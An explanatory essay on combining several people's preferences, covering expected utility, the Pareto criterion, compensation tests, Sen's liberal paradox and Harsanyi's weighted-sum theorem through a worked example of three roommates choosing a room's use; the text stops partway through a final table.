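# Combining many people's preferences: the Pareto criterion and interpersonal comparison of utility

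## Preferences, utility scales and the Pareto criterion

Preference aggregation means turning several people's preferences into one choice or ranking for the group. It is studied in welfare economics, which judges policies by their effects on people's well-being, and in social choice theory, which covers voting and other rules for collective decisions. The Pareto criterion, named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), ranks one option above another when at least one person prefers it and nobody finds it worse. When people's preferences over two options conflict, the criterion doesn't rank them, and doing so usually requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, a claim about how one person's position or gain compares with another's.

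Three people, Mara, Tom and Lena, share a room and must agree on one use for it. They can choose one of five ideas or leave the room empty.

| Use of the room | Mara | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nursery | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Garden room | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Library | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Store | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are utilities, which represent how a person ranks both options and lotteries over options. A lottery yields each of several options with a stated probability. Within one column, a higher number means that the person prefers that use. So Mara and Tom both want the workshop most, while Lena wants the nursery most and is indifferent between a workshop and an empty room. Mara is indifferent between a nursery and an empty room.

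### Where the numbers come from

A ranking alone would not be enough to fill in the table. Lena ranks the nursery first, then the library, the garden room and the store, with the workshop and nothing tied for last. The numbers 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent that order, and so do 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Economists call such numbers ordinal. We can't use them to determine whether Lena would prefer the library for certain or a coin toss between the nursery and nothing. The coin toss averages 2 on the first set of numbers, below the library's 3, but 5 on the second, above the library's 3.

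The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the solution to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book made the method standard. They proposed asking people about lotteries. A person's best option is assigned 1 and the worst 0. Mara then chooses between the garden room for certain and a lottery that gives her the workshop with probability p and otherwise nothing. If p is 0.5 she takes the garden room, and if p is 0.99 she takes the lottery. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. For Mara that probability is 0.9, so the garden room has a utility of 0.9 on her scale. The nursery has a utility of only 0.2 on Tom's scale, because he is indifferent between it and a 0.2 chance of his workshop with an empty room otherwise. He therefore cannot think the nursery much better than an empty room.

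Once the numbers are in place, they also rank lotteries that nobody asked about. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

Tom's expected utility from a coin toss between the garden room and the nursery is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. His utility for the store is also 0.4, so he should be indifferent between the coin toss and the store.

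Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that some utility function's expected value ranks lotteries just as a person does if and only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. A person whose preferences run in a circle might pay for a series of trades that ends where it began. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Without it, adjusting the lottery's probabilities might never reach a point of indifference. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

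People do not always choose as expected utility theory requires. The French economist Maurice Allais constructed the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In one version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first choice is between a lottery that pays $2,400 whatever the ticket and one that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing either way, and the options are $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 or $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500 lottery. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both preferences, although many people see nothing irrational in holding them together.

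Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: risk aversion of this kind, infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare, and imprecise probabilities. Mara, Tom and Lena meet the four conditions by stipulation. For actual groups, this is an assumption that is sometimes false.

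### What the scale leaves open

The choice of 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst was arbitrary. Suppose that someone replaces a person's utility U by aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The expected value of the new numbers over a lottery is

p₁(aU(x₁) + b) + … + pₙ(aU(xₙ) + b) = a × EU + b

because the probabilities add up to 1. If one lottery had a higher expected utility than another before the change, it still has one afterwards, so the new numbers describe exactly the same preferences. Take a = 4 and b = 1 for Lena. The nursery moves from 1 to 5, nothing from 0 to 1 and the library from 0.55 to 3.2. A coin toss between the nursery and nothing now comes to 3, and she still prefers the library, as she did when the figures were 0.5 and 0.55. Temperature works in the same way: Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and their unit and agree on which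 day was warmer.

The rewriting preserves the relative size of the steps within one person's column. Lena's step from nothing to the library (0.55) is larger than her step from the library to the nursery (0.45), and this remains true for every a and b. The comparison also describes what she would choose. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the general rule that a person's gain in moving from A to A′ exceeds the gain in moving from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. For Lena, this means that she prefers the library to a coin toss between the nursery and nothing.

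No such test connects one person's column with another's. Mara and Lena each have a 1 in the table only because each has a best option. Mara may have wanted a workshop for twenty years, while Lena may care little about any of the six options and only slightly prefer the nursery. Their answers about lotteries would be the same if both cared a great deal, or if neither did. Even Mara and Tom, who agree on the best option, the worst outcome and the 0.5 for the library, might differ enormously in how much the room matters to them. The 0-to-1 scale is a way of writing down each person's preferences, and adding up the rows as they stand assumes a comparison between people. The workshop has the highest total, 2, but doubling Lena's column, which still represents the same preferences, puts the garden room ahead with 2.4.

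### Levels, differences and well-being

Comparisons between people come in two kinds. A comparison of levels concerns who is better off, for instance whether Mara with a library would be better off than Lena with a store. A comparison of differences concerns who gains more, for instance whether Mara would gain more than Lena if the store became a library. Harsanyi illustrates the second kind with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. An owner who wants to give it to whichever friend would enjoy the concert most has to compare the friends' gains, but need not know which of them has the happier life. The person who is worse off can easily be the one who would gain less. Lena might be ill and miserable and get little from any use of the room, while Mara, already contented, would get a great deal from a workshop.

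As Harsanyi points out, anyone who accepts von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and can compare levels of utility across people can also compare differences. Suppose we knew that Mara with an empty room is exactly as well off as Lena with the store, and that Mara with the garden room is exactly as well off as Lena with the nursery. Then Mara's gain from 0 to 0.9 equals Lena's gain from 0.4 to 1, so one unit on Mara's scale equals two thirds of a unit on Lena's. The converse fails, because knowing how to convert the units doesn't tell us how the zeros of the two scales line up, so we still can't tell who is better off. Many economists and philosophers doubt that either kind of comparison is meaningful.

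Even one person's utility measures only what that person prefers, and people prefer things for many reasons besides their own good. Lena might want the nursery for the sake of a neighbour's children, though she expects only noise from it herself. Tom might want the workshop because he wrongly expects to take up carpentry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, few people believe that satisfying just any preference constitutes well-being, although a number of authors defend refined versions of the idea. One such version counts only the preferences a person would have if well informed, which would exclude Tom's preference for the workshop but not obviously Lena's for the nursery.

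The lottery method makes the utilities harder to interpret. Mara's 0.9 for the garden room may mean that she likes it almost as much as the workshop, or that she dislikes gambling and would settle for any decent certainty. Her interview answers are consistent with both. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected on such grounds to using these utilities in ethics. They thought that the numbers merely express attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed. The objection has some force if we read the table as a record of how much each person would enjoy the room, but much less if we read it more modestly, as a record of what each person would choose, gambles included.

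### The Pareto criterion

Some judgments about the group need no comparison between people. A change from option x to option y is a Pareto improvement if at least one person prefers y to x and nobody finds y worse. In terms of utilities, Uᵢ(y) ≥ Uᵢ(x) for every person i, and Uᵢ(y) > Uᵢ(x) for at least one. Each inequality compares two numbers in the same person's column, so it still holds if anyone's scale is given a new zero or unit. Turning the store into a library is a Pareto improvement that all three welcome. Turning the empty room into a workshop is also a Pareto improvement, although Lena is indifferent.

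An option is Pareto-efficient if no feasible Pareto improvement on it exists. Economists sometimes call this strong Pareto efficiency. Weak Pareto efficiency is easier to satisfy, because it requires only that no feasible change would make everyone strictly better off by their own ranking. If the landlord allows only a workshop or nothing, leaving the room empty is weakly efficient because Lena would not gain from the workshop. It is not strongly efficient, because Mara and Tom would gain and Lena would be no worse off. "Pareto-efficient" without a qualifier means the strong version here. Economists call an option dominated when another option, or a lottery over other options, is a Pareto improvement on it.

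The definitions don't settle what "better" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that some variants judge an improvement by people's preferences and others by some notion of their well-being. These can give different results for Tom, who prefers the workshop to the store but may be no better off with it if he never picks up a chisel. If utilities measure preference, the move from store to workshop counts as a gain for him either way.

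A Pareto improvement is hard to object to, at least if the preferences are sound, but such improvements are rare. Moving from the workshop to the nursery makes Lena better off and Mara and Tom worse off, so the criterion ranks neither use above the other. Most public policies also hurt some people to benefit others, so the criterion usually can't be used to judge them. Pareto efficiency is also not enough to recommend an option. The workshop is efficient because no other option or lottery gives Mara as much, but it gives Lena her worst possible result. The nursery is also efficient, and it gives Mara her worst possible result.

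A group in this position can begin by ruling out its dominated options, including any dominated only by a lottery over other options. To choose among the rest, it will usually need to weight its members' utilities. It therefore needs to know which comparisons between people's utilities a given rule requires, what evidence could support them, and whether a formula can replace that evidence. Preferences about other people, bargaining, coalitions and disagreement about facts complicate the choice further. All of these problems also arise when an AI system serves several people at once.

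## Ruling out options that everyone finds worse

A group can find its dominated options in two steps. It first compares the options in pairs, using only each person's ranking, and removes any option if another is a Pareto improvement on it. It then tests each remaining option against lotteries over the others, which also requires each person's utilities.

Comparing the options for the shared room in pairs rules out two of them. Everyone prefers the store to an empty room, so the empty room is ruled out. The store gives each person 0.4, while the garden room gives Mara 0.9, Tom 0.6 and Lena 0.45, so the store is ruled out too. Switching between any two of the remaining options, the workshop, nursery, garden room and library, would leave at least one person worse off. For instance, the library stays because Lena prefers it to the garden room, though Mara and Tom don't.

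Now consider a lottery that gives an 80% chance of the garden room and a 20% chance of the nursery:

- Mara: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72
- Tom: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- Lena: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56

The library gives them utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, so all three prefer the lottery, though Tom and Lena prefer it only slightly. Tom does at least as well as with the library only if the chance of the garden room is 75% or more, and Lena does so only if that chance is no more than about 81.8%. Any lottery between those limits dominates the library.

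No lottery removes the other three. The workshop and the nursery are safe because each is somebody's only favourite. To replace the garden room, a lottery over the other options would have to give Mara at least 0.9 and Lena at least 0.45, which makes 1.35 together. Their two numbers add up to at most 1.05 for any other option, and a lottery can only average those sums. (The addition is just a quick way to check two inequalities at once. It doesn't assume that Mara's unit is worth the same as Lena's.)

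With more people and options, a computer can do the search. To test an option x, it looks for probabilities pⱼ over the options, none negative and all adding up to 1, that make the total surplus

Σᵢ (Σⱼ pⱼUᵢ(j) − Uᵢ(x))

as large as possible, on condition that no person's own surplus is negative. If the largest total is above zero, some lottery dominates x. If it is zero, x is efficient. Rewriting someone's scale changes the size of the total but not whether it is above zero. This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly.

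But the lottery step assumes more than the pairwise step. After the draw, someone will always wish the group had chosen the library (Lena if the garden room comes up, Mara and Tom if the nursery does), so the three must be able to bind themselves to the result. They must also rank lotteries by expected utility, which someone with preferences like those in Allais's example may not do. If they can't or won't let chance decide, the lottery isn't feasible and the library stays on the list.

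An efficient option isn't always better than a dominated one. The workshop is efficient and the store isn't, but moving from the store to the workshop would take Lena from 0.4 to 0. We can rule out the store because the garden room is better for everyone, but that doesn't give us a reason to choose the workshop.

### How few pairs it ranks

Six options make 15 pairs, and the Pareto criterion ranks 7 of them. Five of those rankings only put a use of the room above leaving it empty, and the other two put the garden room and the library each above the store.

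Larger groups fare worse. Suppose that each of n people prefers x to y or y to x with equal probability, independently of the others. The chance that all of them prefer x is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them prefer y is the same, so the criterion ranks the pair with probability

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

For three people that is 25%, and for ten it is about 0.2%. People who share a room or a country agree about many things, so their preferences aren't coin flips, which is why Mara, Tom and Lena do better than 25%. But in a large group, agreement has to be nearly total to make much difference. If each person independently has a 90% chance of preferring x, ten people are unanimous about 35% of the time, and a hundred people are unanimous less than once in 30,000 times.

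When the criterion leaves two options unranked, we can't assume they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the rule that treats them as equal the Pareto extension procedure. The procedure ranks every pair, but often breaks transitivity. In the room example, the criterion doesn't rank the garden room against the nursery, or the nursery against the store, so the procedure makes each pair equally good. Transitivity would then make the garden room and the store equally good, but everybody prefers the garden room.

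Both versions give each member a kind of veto, so one member with opposing preferences can block most or all of the rankings. Suppose a fourth person, Otto, moves in, and his preferences are the exact reverse of Mara's, so that his utility for each option is 1 minus hers. Six of the seven rankings disappear. The nursery still ranks above the empty room, because Mara, and therefore Otto, is indifferent between them. If Mara had no ties in her ranking, no option would be a Pareto improvement on any other.

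Even with Otto included, the group can improve on the library with a lottery that gives a 32% chance of the workshop, 48% of the nursery and 20% of the garden room. Mara gets exactly 0.5, the same as from the library, so Otto is indifferent too. Tom gets 0.536 and Lena 0.57, both more than they get from the library. To block this as well, Otto must oppose whatever the other three agree on. If his utility is minus the sum of theirs, any change that helps one of them and hurts none makes him worse off. Every option is then efficient, even the empty room. The other three may think that Otto shouldn't be allowed to block everything, but they can't derive this from the Pareto criterion, under which his preferences count like anyone else's.

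### Distribution and the status quo

The criterion also ignores how gains are spread. Suppose the three have €100 to divide, and each wants as much as possible and doesn't care how much the others get. They can divide the money in 5,151 ways using whole euros. All of these are efficient, including giving Mara everything, because any change would take money from someone. A Pareto improvement can also benefit only one person. If each has €10 and Mara then receives another €1,000, that is a Pareto improvement, and it would still be one if she had started with a million.

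None of this makes the criterion false. Someone who cares about equality can accept it and say that much more matters when people's interests conflict. (Some egalitarians would reject even the criterion, if the gain goes to a person who is already far ahead.)

A group makes a much stronger claim if it uses the criterion as a veto rule, which allows a change only if nobody objects. The outcome then depends on the room's current use, and the rule protects whoever that use suits. If the room is a workshop, Mara and Tom will block every alternative, and if it is a nursery, Lena will. If it is a store, the group could turn it into a garden room but would then make no further change, because Lena would object to a workshop and Mara to a nursery.

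The ranking claim does not support the veto rule. It leaves the workshop and the nursery unranked, so it is no more a reason to keep the workshop than to replace it with a nursery. The veto rule needs the further assumption that the existing arrangement should stand whenever people disagree. There may be reasons for that in some cases, such as when people have made plans around the arrangement or have a right to what they hold. But those reasons have to be argued for separately, which will be hard if the workshop is there only because Mara and Tom moved in first.

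### Compensation that nobody pays

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto criterion to policies that harm some people, without comparing different people's utility. Kaldor's example, as the economist Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. On Kaldor's test, the repeal was an improvement if the gainers could have fully compensated the landowners and still been better off, whether or not they actually paid. Kaldor thought that whether landowners should receive compensation was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

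Under the test now named after Hicks, a change instead passes if the losers could not, before it takes place, pay the gainers enough to give it up.

Suppose the room is now a nursery. Mara would pay up to €400 and Tom up to €300 to turn it into a workshop, and Lena would accept the change in return for €600. Mara and Tom could pay Lena that amount, which is €100 less than the most they would pay together, so the change passes Kaldor's test. If they pay her a little over €600, all three prefer the result, and the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement. If they don't pay her, Lena goes from her best option to her worst.

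Two years after Kaldor and Hicks published, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. For example, suppose Mara and Lena will share the fruit from a garden and can choose between two planting plans. Mara likes a box of apples as much as two boxes of pears. Lena likes a box of pears as much as two boxes of apples. So we can write Mara's utility as 2 × apples + pears, and Lena's as apples + 2 × pears.

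| | Mara's boxes | Lena's boxes | Mara's utility | Lena's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 apples | 6 apples, 4 pears | 4 | 14 |
| Plan 2 | 4 apples, 6 pears | 2 pears | 14 | 4 |
| Plan 2, if Mara gives Lena 6 pears | 4 apples | 8 pears | 8 | 16 |
| Plan 1, if Lena gives Mara 6 apples | 8 apples | 4 pears | 16 | 8 |

Moving from plan 1 to plan 2 helps Mara and hurts Lena. But under plan 2 Mara could give Lena six boxes of pears, which would leave them with 8 and 16. Both numbers are higher than under plan 1, so the move passes Kaldor's test.

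Moving back from plan 2 to plan 1 helps Lena and hurts Mara. But under plan 1 Lena could give Mara six boxes of apples, which would leave them with 16 and 8, both higher than under plan 2. This move also passes, so by this test each plan is better than the other. Wasteful sharing doesn't cause the contradiction, because within each plan no remaining trade would benefit both. The scales don't cause it either, because each step only checks which basket of fruit Mara prefers and which Lena prefers.

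Scitovsky required that a change pass the test and that the reverse change fail it. Neither of the two plans then counts as better, which removes the contradiction. But the result of his double test still depends on how the fruit is divided. Plan 2 passes against plan 1 if the six boxes of pears are handed over but not otherwise, though the harvest is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the double test can produce intransitive rankings. In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed comparing all the utility combinations that people could reach under each alternative by redistributing its goods. An alternative is better only if its frontier, the outer edge of those combinations, lies entirely outside the other's. Neither plan 1 nor plan 2 passes this test against the other, because their frontiers cross. A harvest of eight boxes of each fruit would pass against both, but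 groups seldom have an option that gives them more of everything.

Applied studies usually add up amounts of money instead of tracing transfers of goods. One such amount is the compensating variation, the most that a person could give up after a change and still be as well off as before. (For a loser it is negative.) Robin Boadway found in 1974 that the sum of these amounts can be positive both for a move and for the move back. This can happen even when the total quantity of every good stays the same and both distributions are efficient, so neither move passes Kaldor's test. The measure uses the prices that hold after the move. At those prices, people can usually regain their old level of satisfaction for less than their old basket would cost, by buying more of whatever has become cheaper. The old baskets together cost as much as the new ones, since the totals haven't changed, so the sum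 is positive. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the problem disappears if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same, and practical studies generally assume constant relative prices.

Some lawyers and philosophers have concluded that reversals discredit cost-benefit analysis, as *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports. Others think that reversals are rare. In *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe revisit their 2012 claim that, with fixed production possibilities, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they grow richer. The paper is an erratum, which suggests some caution about any simple rule for when reversals occur.

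Kaldor's test has trouble with some changes that make everyone worse off. Suppose Mara has four boxes of apples and Lena has four boxes of pears, which gives each a utility of 8. A new plan yields five boxes of each fruit, but Mara gets all the pears and Lena all the apples, so each falls to 5. They could swap and reach 10 each. If the test requires only that redistribution could make everyone better off than before, the new plan passes even if they never swap. Lozada (2021) concludes more generally that, in economies with production, a change that increases the total of goods passes Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off.

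The deeper objection is that the test doesn't require the gainers to pay. If they do compensate the losers, the Pareto criterion is enough and we don't need a new test. If they don't, Lena is still worse off, even though they could have compensated her. Approving the change from nursery to workshop without payment means judging that Mara's and Tom's gains justify her loss. The test does this by treating a euro as equally important whoever gains or loses it. This is a judgement about distribution, which Kaldor had hoped to leave to politics. The test also tends to favour the rich, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because they are willing to pay more for what they want. Lena may have asked for only €600 because she is behind on her rent, and Mara may have offered €400 because she would hardly notice it.

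A defender can reply that a society makes thousands of such decisions. If it always takes the option with the larger money gains, most people will lose on some decisions and win on others, and may do better overall than if every loser could stop a change. This is a fair point when losses fall more or less at random, but it fails for people who keep losing, and the poor are likely to be among them for the reason just given. Some versions of cost-benefit analysis partly address this complaint by multiplying each person's willingness to pay by a weight before adding, but somebody then has to choose and defend the weights.

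### When everyone agrees and someone's liberty is at stake

So far the Pareto criterion has looked too weak. Amartya Sen argued in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that it can also be too strong, because it can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty.

His example involves two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

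| | Lewd | Prude |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads | Nobody reads |
| Middle | Lewd reads | Prude reads |
| Worst | Nobody reads | Lewd reads |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would rather Prude had to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

Now suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so society should rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so society should rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto criterion society should too. These rankings form a circle, so whichever option a planner picks, another ranks above it. If the planner lets each man decide for himself,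 Lewd reads the book, even though both men would have preferred Prude to read it.

Sen generalised the example. He called a person decisive over a pair of options if society must rank the pair as that person does, whatever anyone else prefers. Minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair. The theorem is that no rule for turning individual rankings into a social one can do all of the following:

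- accept every possible combination of individual rankings;
- avoid circles in the social ranking;
- rank x above y whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y;
- satisfy minimal liberalism.

Sen's argument uses only rankings, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing utilities. The argument also needs only the least controversial kind of Pareto improvement, one that everybody strictly prefers. The conflict doesn't depend on mistaken or conflicting beliefs about the facts either, though these can also make a unanimous preference a poor guide. Sen's paper set off a long debate, and Erasmo's *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* follows it through two main rounds between the 1970s and the 1990s.

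A common reply is that people can contract out of their rights. A right to decide what you read surely includes a right to promise to read something. In a passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two men agree that Prude alone will read the book. Both prefer this to Lewd's reading it, and nobody has forced either of them. Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker liberty condition in 1974 that allows such deals and is consistent with the Pareto principle. If Prude has first refusal of the single copy, he doesn't need a contract. He takes the book because he knows that Lewd will read it otherwise.

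I think this reply, in its modest form, succeeds in showing that two people may reach the Pareto improvement without violating anyone's liberty.

It doesn't show that a planner may order Prude to read when the two have made no deal. A deal can also be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up his claim to the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, so someone would have to make him finish it. And Prude might refuse to bargain at all, because he can wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book and still think that Lewd's reading is none of his business.

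Other critics object to Sen's account of a right as a power to fix part of society's ranking. One can instead think of it as a permission to act. Prude may pick up the book or leave it, and how society should rank the outcome is a separate question. This fits everyday talk about rights better, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty, because people who act within their rights can still end up with an outcome that all of them find worse than another.

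Another reply is to disregard meddlesome preferences, meaning preferences about matters that are properly someone else's to decide. Suppose we count only what each man wants for his own reading. Lewd then prefers "Lewd reads" to the other two options and is indifferent between those. Prude ranks "Prude reads" last and is indifferent between the other two. "Lewd reads" is now a Pareto improvement on both alternatives and matches what each man would choose for himself, so the conflict disappears. A related proposal keeps all preferences but restricts the theorem to groups whose members are tolerant enough not to have meddlesome ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several authors have shown that suitable restrictions of this kind make the Pareto principle compatible with minimal liberalism.

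Restricting the theorem to tolerant groups doesn't help a group that contains a Lewd and a Prude. Disregarding their meddlesome preferences does help, but someone must first decide which preferences are meddlesome, and knowing what people prefer isn't enough to decide that. Lena's wish for a nursery for the sake of a neighbour's children also concerns other people, yet few would call it meddling. Filtering preferences this way also gives up part of what made the Pareto criterion attractive, since the group may now choose an option even though every member, all things considered, prefers the same alternative.

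## Why a consistent group choice adds up weighted utilities

With the dominated options gone, Mara, Tom and Lena still have to choose between the workshop, the nursery and the garden room. Suppose they leave the choice to their landlord, who wants to do right by all three and ranks lotteries as consistently as each of them does. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that her ranking must then match the one we would get by multiplying each person's utility by a weight for that person and adding the results. She may never have thought of adding anything, and none of Harsanyi's premises involves addition.

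### The theorem

Take a set of options and all the lotteries over them. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over the lotteries meet the four conditions of expected utility theory, so a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries also meet those conditions, so a utility function W represents them.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is Pareto indifference.

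It follows that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant c such that

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c

Harsanyi explains in a note that the group's preferences are one individual's judgments about what is best for society, so W can represent the judgments of the landlord, a government planner, or Mara when she tries to be impartial. Two such people can accept all three premises and still use different weights. But they must agree on the probabilities, because the theorem does not extend from known risks to uncertainty, where people's beliefs can differ (Mongin and Pivato 2018).

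Pareto indifference is a weak condition, and it even allows negative weights. Take W = Mara's utility + Tom's − Lena's. If all three are indifferent between two lotteries, W is the same for both, so the condition holds. But W is 0 for the empty room and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the nursery. The group would leave the room empty, although Tom and Lena prefer the nursery and Mara doesn't mind. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that a formal guarantee against this needs one more postulate. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists the possibilities, condensing a 1991 paper by the economist John Weymark:

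| Condition on the group | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | May have any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does the group | None negative |
| Strong Pareto: in addition, if at least one of them prefers p, the group prefers p | All positive |

Two lotteries show the difference between the last two rows. The first gives a 40% chance of the garden room and a 60% chance of the nursery. The second gives a 36% chance of the workshop and otherwise nothing. Mara and Tom each get an expected utility of 0.36 from either lottery, while Lena gets 0.78 from the first and 0 from the second. A group that gives Lena a weight of zero is indifferent between the lotteries, which semistrong Pareto permits and strong Pareto doesn't.

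Suppose that for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. This condition is called Independent Prospects, and under it only one set of weights fits the group's preferences, apart from multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. We have just found such a pair for Lena. For Mara, one such pair is the garden room and a lottery with a 51% chance of the workshop, 45% of the nursery and 4% of nothing. Tom gets 0.6 either way and Lena 0.45, but Mara gets 0.9 from the garden room and 0.51 from the lottery. A pair exists for Tom as well.

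Independent Prospects fails when two people want exactly the same things or exactly the opposite. Otto's utility for each option was 1 minus Mara's. Call Mara's utility U, and suppose the landlord gives her a weight of 2 and Otto a weight of 1. Their part of the sum is 2U + (1 − U) = U + 1, which ranks every lottery just as a weight of 1 for Mara and 0 for Otto would. Nobody could tell from the landlord's choices whether Otto counted. In such cases, strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits the group's choices.

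### A proof

According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any result for one person can be combined with any result for another. Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. The assumption fails for the shared room, because no use of the room gives both Mara her workshop and Lena her nursery. But the theorem can be proved without this assumption, and the main idea of such a proof is geometric.

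Each lottery can be plotted as a point whose three coordinates are the expected utilities of Mara, Tom and Lena. The workshop is at (1, 1, 0) and the nursery at (0, 0.2, 1). A coin toss between them is at (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), halfway between the two points. Every mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between their points, so the points of all the lotteries form a convex set, a solid with no dents or holes. In the room example, this solid is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Its corners are the workshop, the nursery, the garden room and the empty room, and the library and the store lie inside it.

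Different lotteries can share a point. The library is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.55), and so is a lottery that gives about 24.6% workshop, 42.3% nursery, 28.2% garden room and 4.9% nothing. Everyone is indifferent between the two, so by Pareto indifference the group is as well. The group's utility, which we call G, therefore depends only on the point.

Since the group also satisfies expected utility theory, its utility for a mixture is the average of its utilities for the parts, weighted by their probabilities. Halfway between two points, G is halfway between its values at those points, and the same holds for any other fraction of the way. So G changes at a constant rate along every straight line in the solid.

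A function that does this on a convex set must have the form a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + c, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the coordinates. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) also bases its version of the proof on this fact. For the tetrahedron we can check it directly. We choose a₁, a₂, a₃ and c so that the formula equals G at the four corners. This gives four linear equations in four unknowns, which have exactly one solution because the corners don't all lie in one plane. Every other point is a mixture of the corners, and at a mixture both G and the formula equal the same weighted average of their corner values, so G equals the formula everywhere.

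Suppose the landlord writes her utility for an empty room as 0, and on that scale has 2 for the workshop, 1.7 for the nursery and 2.175 for the garden room. The constant c is then 0, and the weights must satisfy

a₁ + a₂ = 2

0.2a₂ + a₃ = 1.7

0.9a₁ + 0.6a₂ + 0.45a₃ = 2.175

The solution gives weights of 1 for Mara, 1 for Tom and 1.5 for Lena. The landlord must then give the library 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.55 = 1.825, because any other number would break one of the premises.

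*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group only nearly respects the Pareto principle, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The weighted sum follows mainly from requiring the group itself to satisfy expected utility theory. Without that premise, G could be any function of the point. For example, the landlord might judge each option or lottery by the lowest of the three expected utilities, using the table's numbers as they stand. The library then gets 0.5, the garden room 0.45 and the nursery 0, but a lottery with an 80% chance of the garden room and a 20% chance of the nursery gets 0.52. She would prefer the library to either of the other two rooms, yet prefer the lottery between them to the library. An expected-utility maximiser can't have these preferences, because the lottery's utility is an average of the two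 rooms' utilities and can't exceed the library's if both are lower.

### Which room the weights select

Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, so we can set Mara's weight at 1. To keep the example simple, we also set Tom's at 1 and call Lena's w.

| Use of the room | Weighted total | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Garden room | 1.5 + 0.45w | 1.95 | 2.4 | 2.85 |
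| Nursery | 0.2 + w | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Library | 1 + 0.55w | 1.55 | 2.1 | 2.65 |

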